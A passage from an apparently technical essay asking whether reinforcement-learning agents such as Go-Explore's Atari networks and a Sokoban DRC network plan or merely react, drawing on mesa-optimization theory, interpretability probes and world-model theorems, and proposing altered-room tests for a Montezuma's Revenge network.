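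Later systems divide planning differently. In *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025), a language model uses a global world model to pick an archived state and a local one to explore from it. In *LLM-First Search* (2025), the language model decides at each step whether to continue or turn back. If it turns back, a program uses a queue outside the model to supply the alternative that the model had rated highest.

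Agents that play Pokémon often rely on an external map. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes one whose software automatically records each explored tile and how often it was visited, and condenses the history every 100 turns. To find a path, the model has to simulate a path-finding algorithm "mentally" and check the result against the map. The Pokémon Red agent in *Orak* (2025) can instead call a tool that finds a path to given coordinates and walks it. The character might take the same steps in both cases, even though a language model found the route in one and ordinary code found it in the other.

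Few comparisons show how much this outside support contributes. The Gemini team found that changing the model while keeping the software fixed strongly affected progress, but that doesn't show how any of the models would do without the map. *Porimon* (2026) tested the support in Pokémon battles. More detailed game information, including exact damage calculations, improved the agent's results, but the evidence on whether a long-term memory of earlier battles helped was inconclusive. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) reports that an agent for a strategy game did worse without the step that combines its current memory with past episodes. The paper doesn't include a test with the past episodes removed, on the grounds that the agent would then work much like an earlier one.

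### Where to draw the boundary

An obvious objection to this view is that the word "planner" would no longer distinguish any system from any other. Training always searches through possible weights, so if a planner can include whatever helped to produce the behaviour, every trained network is part of one, even a network that has only memorized a list of button presses. Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap would also be part of one if the planner included the cap's designer.

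The best reply is to count something as part of the agent only if it runs after training. This excludes the process that adjusted the weights, which has stopped by then, and the archive that found a robustified network's route, because the network plays without it. It includes Agent57's episodic memory and a tree search that programmers have built around a network. This rule is reasonably strict, but it doesn't require every part of the agent to be made of weights.

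Policy-based Go-Explore does not fit the view well under this rule. During training, the archive and the network search together, as each new cell becomes a starting point for further exploration. In the test, the system looks up the highest-scoring cell and gives the network the recorded route to follow. It does not predict or compare the results of other routes from the agent's current position. Intelligent Go-Explore fits the view better because its archive keeps growing while the system works on the task, and the language model keeps choosing among the stored alternatives.

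The boundary between agent and training algorithm can also depend on what people deploy. Latent Go-Explore's training returns both a goal-conditioned policy and the data the agent collected. People who deploy only the policy lose the data that could be used to plan new routes, and they have to supply the policy's goals some other way.

An experiment could measure how much the network needs the archive. Researchers could give a trained policy-based network only the final cell of a recorded route and withhold the rest. The preliminary trials suggest that it would fail to reach distant goals, but the networks in those trials had trained without routes, while the final networks had practised following them for billions of frames. If a final network could still reach the far end of the temple, it would have learned the way itself, and would depend on the archive much less than it seems to.

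## Do the finished networks plan or only react?

A network that could reach the far end of the temple on its own still might not be planning. It could have learned a response to each screen that leads to the next one. The three views imply different behavior in the finished network. If the training procedure did all the searching, the network should only react. If the network learned to explore, it should sometimes choose between routes during play. If the network and archive plan together, the network should stop making those choices without the archive.

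### Three conditions for planning

Researchers usually say that an agent plans if it consults a world model before it acts, as MuZero does. The networks that beat Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall have no built-in world model, so this definition would settle the question before anyone looked inside them. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use a looser one. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and they count a network as planning if it meets three conditions:

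1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence which action it takes.

The network can make its predictions in any way, with or without a separate model of the game.

A purely reactive network could meet some of these conditions by accident. If Joe always goes from the first room to the same second room, the network's activations in the first room may contain information about the second without the network having compared it with any alternative. A network can also make a prediction without using it to choose actions. Go-Explore's networks have one output for the action and another that predicts future reward, and only the training algorithm uses the prediction.

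### A network that plans in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues tested their definition on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush and colleagues studied a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) agent, a design that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019. It has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, it runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. The agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning over 250 million steps, without a world model or a search algorithm. Researchers already suspected DRC agents of planning, because they outperform MuZero at Sokoban and solve more levels when given extra time to compute. Learned reactions might produce the same behaviour without planning,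 so Bush and colleagues looked inside the network.

The analysis started with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both had five possible outputs: up, down, left, right and never. The smallest probes used only the 32 activations for that square and had 160 adjustable weights, far too few to solve Sokoban on their own.

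Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, Bush and colleagues scored the probes by macro F1, which gives each of the five answers equal weight. If "never" were right 90% of the time, a probe that always predicted it would have an accuracy of 90% but a macro F1 of only about 0.19. The probes did far better when given the network's activations than when given the board itself, so the network had evidently computed where the agent and the boxes would go.

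The researchers then drew the decoded answers on the board as arrows. The arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and the paths grew over successive ticks, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the network first laid out a short, blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. In others it changed which box would go to which target.

They also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The decoded plans became better predictions of the agent's later actions, as one would expect of a search that needs time. A reactive network might also take a few ticks to settle on a response, so the result suggests search but doesn't prove it.

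To test whether the plans controlled the agent, Bush and colleagues edited them. A probe gives answer k the score w_k · g, where g is the list of numbers for a square and w_k is the list of weights the probe learned for that answer. Adding w_k to g raises the score by the squared length of w_k, which pushes the network towards representing answer k at that square.

They built levels with a short route and a long one, which the agent normally solved by the short route. In one set, the routes led the agent to the boxes, and in the other, they led a box to its target. They designed 25 levels of each type and rotated and reflected them to make 200 of each. In each level, the researchers wrote "never" onto squares of the short route and a direction onto the start of the long one. They counted this intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

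| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits from the random probes were about the same size but in arbitrary directions. For the agent's route, their results varied widely (the standard deviation at the third layer is 37.9 points), so random edits sometimes sent the agent the other way. The box results at the third layer are more convincing, because random edits almost never produced the long route there. In both cases the agent still finished the puzzle, so the edit redirected its play without breaking it.

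The plans and the benefit from extra time also appeared together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps. The better a probe could read the plan in a copy, the more additional levels that copy solved when it had five extra steps to think.

### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

Much of the evidence for the second condition, evaluation, consists of example levels in which the network seems to notice a bad route. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence by tracing how another DRC network builds its plans.

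Each of the 32 numbers that a layer stores per square forms a map of the whole board, called a channel. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that record future movement. In a channel for "box moves right", for example, a high value on a square means that a box on that square will go right. They call these path channels. The network uses them as follows:

1. It activates a few squares next to each box and target, which start off the possible paths.
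2. Its weights copy an activation from one square to the next in the same direction, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker connections let a path turn a corner, so paths mostly turn only when they can't go straight on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along the path, which erases its last few steps and lets another path take over.
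4. If two directions compete for a square, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker.

In step 2, the weights encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of a model of the game. Step 3 comes closest to evaluation, because an obstacle at the end of a route can change the decision at the start before the agent moves. The network also has separate channels for the short and long term, so it can keep a plan for a second box while the first is still passing through the same square.

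Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Path channels outnumber the others, but erasing only 37 of them, chosen at random, still cut the rate by 41.3%. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections behind step 4 left both routes active. After the researchers strengthened the connections behind step 2 by a factor of 1.4, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

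How much this resembles deliberation is debatable. The channels do not record how long a route is, and the network usually picks the shorter one because it connects box and target first. Still, the network builds alternatives, drops those that run into obstacles, and acts on what remains. This meets the three conditions, and Taufeeque and colleagues consider the network a mesa-optimizer.

The Sokoban studies therefore show that reinforcement learning can produce a planner without anyone building one in, but not that it usually does. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a DRC without the extra ticks, in a more ordinary image-processing network, and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban also has a new puzzle in every episode, whereas Montezuma's Revenge has the same rooms every time.

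### What the Atari networks have to work with

A robustified Go-Explore network receives the last four frames in colour, shrunk to 80 by 105 pixels. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, it has three convolutional layers (which detect local patterns), two fully connected layers (which combine information from the whole picture), and a recurrent layer that carries information from one step to the next. In the policy-based version, the first fully connected layer also receives the target cell.

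The Atari network runs once per action, while the Sokoban network goes through nine layers of recurrent computation. The Atari network also has no obvious place to store a route. The Sokoban network's memory has the same layout as the board, so it can extend a plan from one square to a neighbouring one. In the Atari network, the fully connected layers mix information from all positions together before it reaches the memory.

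A bigger obstacle is that the screen shows only one room. In Sokoban the agent can see everything it needs for a plan, but a Montezuma network would have to fill in the other rooms from its weights or its memory of the game so far. Planning is still possible, since the network acts about 15 times a second and could spread a computation over many steps. But training would have to produce a harder solution than it did in Sokoban, even though simpler ones work in Montezuma.

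### Forty million points without a plan

The finished networks beat the average human on both games when tested with sticky actions and a random number of no-ops at the start. Atari games in the standard test end after 400,000 frames, and Ecoffet and colleagues found that this cutoff, not the agents' skill, limited the best scores on Montezuma's Revenge. When they removed it, one agent frequently passed 40 million points, over thirty times the human record, after 12.5 million frames, or about 58 hours of play.

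A reactive policy could do this. Such a policy may use memory as well as the current screen, so it can respond to what Joe has already done, but it never compares possible futures. In the first room, it might have learned, in effect, to send Joe down when he is at the top of the ladder without a key, make him jump when the skull is a certain distance away, and send him back up once he has the key. The screen shows which keys he holds, so even turning round doesn't require the network to plan ahead to the door.

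Sticky actions make Joe jump a little late or land a few pixels further on, so the network must respond well to nearby situations too. It had plenty of training to learn this. The hand-made cells for Montezuma's Revenge divide each room into 20 columns and 10 rows, which gives 14,400 positions over three levels of 24 rooms. Robustification took 10 billion frames, or 2.5 billion actions, an average of more than 170,000 actions per position. Joe can't reach many of these positions, so the average for the rest is higher. Moving skulls and different sets of keys multiply the number of situations, but neural networks usually respond to similar pictures in similar ways, so they don't need training on every combination.

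The 40 million points are weaker evidence of planning than they seem. Lehman and colleagues note that the levels after the third differ only in the timing of events and the score on the screen. To get through 1,000 such levels in half of its games, the network would need to survive each one with a probability of about 99.93%. That reliability is remarkable, but it takes no more foresight than playing the first of those levels.

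Pitfall gives slightly better evidence that the networks do more than react, because many of its rooms look alike but require different actions. A network that used only the latest frames would act the same way in all of them. The best Go-Explore networks came close to the maximum score, so they must have distinguished the rooms somehow. The recurrent layer could track where Harry is. The network could also use the on-screen clock, which roughly indicates how far along a fixed route he should be. Either would help the network select the right learned response for each room, but it could do this without choosing the route itself.

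The behaviour of Agent57 and policy-based Go-Explore does not settle the question either. Agent57 may reach new places by following learned responses to its novelty signal, and the policy-based network may have learned only how to get from one cell to the next. On present evidence, the robustified networks in particular are more likely to react than to plan, because reacting explains everything they are known to do and is probably easier to learn. However, good scores do not rule out planning in some of these networks.

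### Tests on altered games

Nobody appears to have published a probing study, an intervention on activations or an altered-room test for a network that beat Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall, so these two games lack the kind of evidence that settled the question for Sokoban.

*HackAtari* (2024) describes a way to alter Atari games whose source code isn't available in the standard learning environment. A program changes values in the console's memory, when a game begins or at each step, to alter what happens on the screen. It can also change the reward to give the agent a different goal. The variations include new colours in Freeway and Boxing, altered play in Boxing and Ms. Pac-Man, and settings for continual learning in Kangaroo and Frostbite. A network that had learned to play Montezuma's Revenge well would be a natural subject for this kind of test.

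The nearest experiment comes from Piriyakulkij and colleagues, whose planning agent uses a world model written by a language model. They rearranged the first task in Montezuma's Revenge, adding skulls and ladders and making the map resemble the game Kangaroo. The agent had seen a demonstration of under 1,000 frames from the original game, in which the player never scored. It had seen no demonstration of the new map. It fetched the key in both versions after at most 3,000 steps of training.

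They also tested a network trained with PPO, the same learning algorithm that Go-Explore uses for robustification. After 20 million steps it had not scored in either version. This result can't show whether a successful network would cope with a new map, because this one had not learned to fetch the key. The planner's result is more useful because it shows what a pass would look like. Its knowledge of ladders and skulls still applied when the map changed, and it could use that knowledge to work out a new route. Its task was easier than that of a network that receives only pixels, because a detector hand-tuned for the game gave it a list of the objects on the screen.

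### A test for a Montezuma network

The Sokoban studies suggest a way to test a finished Montezuma network by altering a room and checking whether the network changes course. Its weights would be fixed so that it could not learn the altered game through further training. The first room is a good place to start because the key and both doors are on screen at once. If researchers changed a room that Joe had not yet reached, the change would not be visible, so even a perfect planner would have no reason to change course.

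One could test this by moving the key to another platform. If Joe went to the old spot and jumped where the key used to be, the network would clearly be following a habit. If he fetched the key from its new place, the result would be harder to interpret, since "go towards the key" is also a habit.

Blocking a passage is more informative. Researchers could keep the door that Joe normally uses locked, even when he has the key, and leave the other one working. They would need to make the block visible, for example by drawing a wall across the door. They should also choose a network that can play on when started in the room behind the other door. The detour would then consist of parts the network can already manage, in an order it has never practised. A planner should turn to the other door before trying the blocked one, or at least soon afterwards.

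A network might fail this test only because the picture looks unfamiliar. Ecoffet and colleagues expect trained policies to be highly confident in their actions even in areas they have never observed, so Joe might walk into the wall for reasons that have little to do with planning. As a control, researchers could make an equally large change to the picture that leaves the usual route open, such as recolouring the door. If the network succeeds with the recoloured door and fails only when the door is blocked, the unfamiliar picture is a less likely explanation.

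The next step would be to test whether the network chooses better with more computing time. In Sokoban nothing moves while the agent stands still, but in Montezuma's Revenge the skull keeps rolling, so researchers could pause the game and run the network 15 times on the same frames, letting its recurrent memory update each time. Taufeeque and colleagues mention a similar test in Sokoban, where showing a DRC network the first screen ten times raised its rate of solved levels by 4.7%. Because a Go-Explore network has never trained on a frozen game, researchers could also try adding idle steps at the very start, where its test games already include a random number of no-ops. If extra time helps the network choose the open door but doesn't help with ordinary jumps, it is probably working out which door to take rather than only reacting.

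Researchers could then record many games and train linear probes on the recurrent layer, one to predict the next room, another to predict the room after that, and so on. The labels are easy to get, because *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* gives the location in the console's memory that stores the current room as a number from 0 to 23.

These probes need a stricter comparison than the ones in Sokoban. On a fixed route, the current room and the keys in hand nearly determine where Joe goes next, so a probe could predict the next five rooms very well from a network that represents only where Joe is. The test should focus on cases where Joe stands in the same room with the same keys but later goes different ways, and the probe should beat a guess based on the room and keys alone. The altered room provides such cases. If the decoded route switches to the open door while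 Joe is still climbing down for the key, the network has revised a plan before acting on it.

Finally, researchers could edit the recurrent layer, as Bush and colleagues did. In an unaltered game, they would add the probe's weights for a room that Joe doesn't normally visit next, see whether he goes there, and compare the result with random edits of the same size. Joe would have to reach the room by a workable path, getting past any skulls, and preferably carry on sensibly from there. Just turning toward it at once would not be enough, because the edit might only have disturbed his next action.

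The same tests would suit an Agent57 network and a policy-based Go-Explore network, and the three views predict different results.

| Test | The training procedure did the searching | The network learned to explore | Network and archive plan together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key moved | Joe goes to the old spot, or heads for any key he can see | Joe finds the key by trying unfamiliar places | Joe fetches the key once the archive has a route to it |
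| Usual door blocked | Joe keeps trying the same door | Joe gives up and tries the other door | Joe changes door when the archive supplies a new route |
| Extra time to compute | No benefit | A benefit if exploring involves comparing routes | No benefit for the network alone |
| Probes for later rooms | No better than a guess from the room and keys | Better than that guess, and the answer changes with the door | Only the target that the archive has supplied |
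| Edited activations | At most, the next few moves change | Joe goes to the chosen room | Joe follows a new target just as well without any editing |

The tests would have to separate two possibilities in the second column. An Agent57 network could try the other door because the novelty reward at the first one had dropped, without comparing the two. Only the last three tests could show whether it was looking ahead. Researchers would also have to decide whether to leave the novelty signal on, since a network that needs the signal to find the other door relies partly on outside memory.

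Positive results would be easier to interpret than negative ones. If a network took the open door, did so more often with extra time, and went wherever an edited plan sent it, it would be hard to argue that it only reacts. If the probes found nothing, the network could still have a plan in a form that a linear probe can't detect. In Sokoban, the researchers knew to look for one arrow per square because the network's memory is laid out like the board, but there is no such guide for a Montezuma network. Failure at the blocked door would be stronger evidence against planning, especially if the network coped with the recoloured one, because whatever plan it might have had would not have helped Joe find another way out.

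## Does a single fixed game reward planning at run time?

Even without results from such tests, we can ask whether training would have favoured a network that plans. Learning to plan takes resources, and a network that plays the same game every time may score just as well by repeating learned responses. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues proposed a way to compare the two. They treat optimization as work that either the base optimizer or the trained network can do, and ask when it is better to leave that work to the network.

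### The two-level argument

"Risks from Learned Optimization" measures optimization in bits. Each bit halves the number of candidate policies, so ten bits narrow 1,024 candidates down to one. The paper hypothesizes that reliably reaching a given level of performance always takes some minimum number of bits. The training algorithm can supply them by tuning the network's reactions during training, or the network can supply them by searching for a good action during play.

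Tuned reactions have to cover every situation the network might meet, while a search only has to deal with the current one. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy model, in which an environment has N instances and each takes a completely different policy to succeed in. The base optimizer chooses x to maximize

(P − f(x))/N + x

- P is the total number of bits the base optimizer applies, which should grow roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.
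- x is the number of bits the network applies through its own search in each instance.
- f(x) is the number of bits the base optimizer has to spend to get a network that can search that well.
- N is the number of instances.

The base optimizer uses f(x) of its P bits to give the network the ability to search, and must divide the remaining P − f(x) bits for tuning reactions among all N instances. The network doesn't have to divide its own x bits, because it can use all of them on the instance it is in.

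Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and training can produce a planner with x = 40 using f(x) = 600 of those bits. The alternative is a reactive network that does no searching, so all 1,000 bits go into its reactions. The table gives the number of bits each network brings to one instance.

| What counts as an instance | N | Reactive network | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole of Montezuma's Revenge | 1 | 1,000 | 440 |
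| Each of its three distinct levels | 3 | 333 | 173 |
| Break-even point | 15 | 67 | 67 |
| Each room in those three levels | 72 | 14 | 46 |
| A round number for comparison | 100 | 10 | 44 |
| Each room in Pitfall | 255 | 4 | 42 |
| Each of a million generated Sokoban levels | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 40 |

The two networks are equal when N = f(x)/x, which here is 600/40 = 15. P does not appear in this ratio, so longer training doesn't change this value of N, although the base optimizer needs at least 600 bits to produce the planner. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for an Atari network.

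### What the result depends on

Much of the planner's advantage comes from the assumption that the instances have nothing in common. If a reaction that works in one room also works in another, the reactive network gains more from its training than the formula predicts. Suppose all 72 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge were combinations of ten kinds of obstacle, and a network only had to learn to get past each kind. N would then be 10, and the reactive network would be ahead, 100 bits to 80.

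The formula also assumes that f(x) doesn't depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues defend this by arguing that a search algorithm looks much the same whatever it searches, though they concede that the two won't be completely independent. In a fixed game, the assumption may favor the planner too much, because a memorized answer earns as much reward as a working search, so training may need more bits to arrive at the search.

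A network's computing power limits how much it can search, and so limits x. If a small network could do only 5 bits of search for the same 600 bits of training, the break-even point would rise to 120 instances, which is more than the number of rooms in Montezuma's Revenge but fewer than in Pitfall.

Finally, the formula counts every extra bit, even those a network doesn't need. If P were 100 times larger, then with 72 instances the reactive network would have 1,389 bits for each room and the planner 1,421. But if 200 bits were enough to get through any room, both networks would get through, and the planner would earn no more points than the reactive network. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about tic-tac-toe, which can be played perfectly with a few simple rules, so search doesn't improve play.

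### Rooms or whole games

The table favours a reactive network if an instance is a whole game and a planner if an instance is a room. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague because an environment can vary at several levels at once. They suggest imagining that the diversity changes at only one level.

For the Atari games, both counts make sense, but for different kinds of planning. Crossing a room is a problem that changes from room to room. Deciding which rooms to visit, and which key to save for which door, is a problem about the whole temple, and its answer is the same every time the game is played. For that decision, N is 1, or 3 if each level needs its own route, and the weights can store the answer. Even if searching within rooms helped, the network would be searching over its next few jumps, not over routes through the temple.

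Counting rooms probably also overstates the case for searching within them. Rooms share ladders, ropes and skulls, so their solutions overlap. Hubinger and colleagues' argument is also strongest where most instances are new to the network, since a planner can adjust to a new situation at once, while a reactive network needs more training. Nothing in these games stays new for long, because Go-Explore's networks practise in the same rooms for billions of frames. Pitfall's look-alike rooms do raise its N, but a network that can tell them apart can store a response for each.

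A fixed game can still reward planning if it keeps producing new situations. Chess always has the same rules and starting position, but players soon reach positions that neither has seen before. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the best programs for chess, Go and shogi search during play, and they think a plain DQN agent would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. Montezuma's Revenge has no opponent to force the player into new situations, and sticky actions make each game only slightly different.

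Sokoban is the clearest example of a game that rewards planning at run time, because each generated level needs its own solution. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, but the Sokoban network that turned out to plan uses a 2019 design. This suggests that the variety of puzzles mattered more than how advanced the system was. The comparison with Atari is loose, though, because the Sokoban network's architecture also suits planning.

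A cleaner experiment would keep the network the same and change only N, the number of training levels. Researchers could train copies of the Sokoban network on one level, ten levels, a hundred and so on, and look for the N at which plans appear. They could do the same with generated temples in the style of Montezuma's Revenge. If the toy model is roughly right, that N would be an estimate of f(x)/x.

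### One very long maze

Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument that does not depend on varied training tasks. Suppose the base optimizer is biased toward policies with short descriptions, and the task is to output a path through one particular maze. Listing the correct turn at each of 10,000 two-way junctions takes 10,000 bits. A program that can solve any maze by trying passages and backing out of dead ends might take 2,000 bits, and its length does not grow with the maze. A strong enough bias toward short descriptions would then produce a general maze-solver, even though training involved only one maze.

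This argument works well for the maze task because the maze is part of the input, so the solver can read the map instead of remembering it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the screen shows only one room, so a network that planned a route through the whole temple would need a map in its weights or memory. A map in the weights adds to the length of the description. It also has to include passages that the best route never uses, so it could easily take more bits than the route.

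The route is short. If Joe changes rooms 100 times and never has more than four exits to choose from, his choices can be listed in 200 bits, about what a computer typically uses to store six of a network's weights. A network won't store the route that efficiently, but replacing the route with a general route-finder would still save very little space. Most of what the network has to learn is how to climb, jump and dodge, and a planner would need those skills too.

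The argument is stronger within a single room, because the ladders, ropes and keys are all on the screen. A compact method for finding a way across any room could replace 72 separate solutions, or 255 in Pitfall. A preference for short descriptions favours general rules over memorized ones, but a general rule need not involve search. For example, "head for the key and jump when a skull comes close" is also compact, and an agent can follow it without searching.

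The strength of that preference is also unclear. Hubinger and colleagues mention several possible sources, including penalties on large weights, limits on network size, and a tendency of neural networks to fit simple functions even when nothing in the training objective rewards simplicity. Evolution faces additional pressure because it acts on DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly. Deep learning doesn't have this bottleneck because it sets the network's weights directly.

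### Little time to think

A preference for fast computation works against planners because it favors working out good responses in advance and storing them. Hubinger and colleagues even conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer, though they call this speculative.

Go-Explore's training does not penalize the network for computing time, but the architecture sets a hard limit because the robustified network has to act after passing each observation through a handful of layers. With only two options per move, there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten moves. A good search would skip most of them, but it would still have to fit into those few layers or continue over several game steps.

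The recurrent layer makes it possible for the agent to plan at run time. Hubinger and colleagues expect this kind of memory to favour mesa-optimizers, because a network can save intermediate results and return to them. But in Montezuma's Revenge the agent has to keep dodging skulls while it plans, and it may need the same memory to keep track of where its character is.

Training also has to be able to find the planner. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it tends to miss solutions that only work once most of their parts exist. A network with half a search algorithm may score no better than a network with none, whereas learning to jump over one skull helps immediately.

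Training also takes far more computation than running the finished network. Robustification for Montezuma's Revenge uses as many frames as 25,000 games of the maximum standard length. In such cases, Hubinger and colleagues expect the base optimizer to do most of the optimizing and leave behind a set of well-tuned heuristics. For these networks, limits on time and depth seem more important than any pressure towards short descriptions, especially since a stored route is already short.

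### Agents that must contain a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can meet a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. If the theorem applied to the Atari networks, they would have at least one ingredient of planning.

The theorem has conditions on the environment and on the agent:

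- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. It is possible to get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change.
- The agent observes the full state and takes a goal as an input. It always acts the same way given the same goal and history.
- A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. For every goal with sequences of up to n subgoals, where n is more than 1, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

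Let P now be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. (It has nothing to do with the P in Hubinger and colleagues' formula.) The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Under sticky actions, a new button press takes effect with a probability of 0.75. For a transition with that probability and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error could be as large as 0.65 when n = 2, a bound that is close to useless. The bound falls to 0.065 when n = 101 and to 0.0065 when n = 10,001. An agent that can handle longer sequences of subgoals therefore has to contain a more accurate model.

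In the proof, an observer extracts the model from the agent's policy by offering the agent bets. In one version, before trying an action 100 times, the agent must commit to one of two goals, either that the action will lead to a certain state at most k times or that it will do so more than k times. If the true probability is 0.75, a competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. By changing k and watching where the agent switches, the observer can estimate the probability as about 0.75 without looking inside the network.

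Richens and colleagues also tested agents that did not meet the conditions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, these agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model was still accurate on average as long as the agents did well on average.

### One goal, or one nearby goal at a time

A robustified Go-Explore network doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. It has no goal input and always pursues points in the same temple, so an observer can't offer it any bets. It also sees only one room at a time, and a treasure collected in Pitfall doesn't come back unless the game restarts. The theorem therefore doesn't show that such a network must contain a model, though it might contain one.

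The network in policy-based Go-Explore comes closer because it takes a goal as input. But the archive supplies one nearby cell at a time, so each goal has a depth of 1. At n = 1, the formula divides by zero and sets no useful limit on the error. Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem, which shows that when an agent's goals concern only the next state, even an optimal policy reveals nothing definite about the transition probabilities. Reaching a Go-Explore cell can take several actions, so neither theorem settles the case of this network. The network gets no practice at choosing between long sequences of subgoals, which is the kind of choice the first theorem's proof uses to extract a model. The archive makes those choices before the network receives its target.

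Even an agent that met every condition might not plan. Richens and colleagues note that their proof shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Replies to the theorem

Several papers have since weakened the theorem's conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, and shows that a smaller family of goals is enough. This removes two of the technical reasons why the theorem might not apply to Atari networks, but the theorem still requires an agent that can pursue many different goals.

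*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement that an agent do well at every goal with the requirement that it do well on average. If one bet wins 75% of the time and the other 25%, an agent that wins at least 90% as often as the best possible agent can choose the worse bet at most 15% of the time. When the agent can't see the full state, doing well at such bets also requires its memory to separate histories that lead to different outcomes. Something similar may happen in Pitfall, where a good network has to remember which of several identical-looking rooms Harry is in, though that is much less than having a map of the other 254. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

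Narrower abilities may imply a narrower model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici, Richens and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent able to carry out a set of basic intentions, such as picking up a block, must have a partial model covering the actions involved. By analogy, a network that can reliably reach neighbouring cells may contain a model of short movements but not of how the rooms connect.

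Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, go further and argue that uniformly good agents are the wrong thing to study. They prove that a suboptimal deterministic agent that acts only on the current state can't stay within any fixed failure rate as goals get deeper. They instead certify a model one transition at a time. In a 625-state maze, they had an agent plan with an incomplete map. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it often went round in loops. A Montezuma network could similarly have an accurate model of the ladder below the key and no model of a corridor that its route avoids.

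*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much the optimal policy for a single reward reveals about the environment. If an observer starts out knowing nothing about an environment with n states and m actions, learning the optimal policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits about it, which is also the number of bits needed to write down one action for every state.

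A table listing one of the 18 Atari actions for each of the 14,400 positions in Go-Explore's hand-made grid would take about 60,000 bits. A table of where every action leads from every position would take about 3.6 million bits, if any position could follow any other. The comparison is crude, because the player's character can only move to nearby positions and the tables leave out the game's skulls and keys. It still shows that a good policy for one goal can contain much less information than a full model.

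Besides a policy, agents like Agent57 learn estimates of the future reward for each action. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) examines when those estimates determine a model of the environment. In a finite deterministic environment, the estimates for a single reward function do so for almost any choice of rewards. One exception is a maze with a single rewarded goal. The value of each square depends only on its distance from the goal, so if two squares are equally far away, the estimates can't show which of them an action leads to. The score in Montezuma's Revenge is zero at almost every step, so it seems closer to the maze's reward than to a typical reward function.

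Randomness makes a single reward even less informative. Letcher and colleagues prove that varying the discount factor or the policy doesn't generally make up for having only one reward. Agent57's 32 policies differ in their discount factors and in how they combine two rewards, score and novelty, so they provide much less variety than 32 separate goals would. The results also don't cover partly hidden environments or rewards that depend on the agent's history, such as novelty.

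In practice, a network trained on only a few goals can learn a lot about how its environment works. Letcher and colleagues trained a network to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions, and from its value estimates they extracted an accurate model of how the arm moves. They used that model to train near-optimal policies for goals the network had never practised, such as reaching a certain speed. The original network contained enough information to plan for the new goals, but a separate algorithm did the planning.

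## Does search during training replace search in the network or teach it?

Programmers can also write the search that runs during play themselves, a case the comparison so far has left out. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that hard-coded optimization, such as a built-in Monte Carlo tree search, might make mesa-optimizers less useful because it leaves less searching for the network to do. They also see a possible safety advantage, since programmers can specify the objective of a search they write or directly train a model of that objective.

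Hubinger and colleagues are describing a search that runs alongside the network whenever it acts, so the network has little need to learn to search. Go-Explore's search ends with training, so the trained network has to act without it, either by searching itself or by relying on memorized solutions. Their argument therefore doesn't support the view that Go-Explore's archive removed the network's need to search.

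Chess programs are a good test case because their networks learn from a tree search, and researchers can then remove the search and examine what the network does alone.

### How a chess network learns from search

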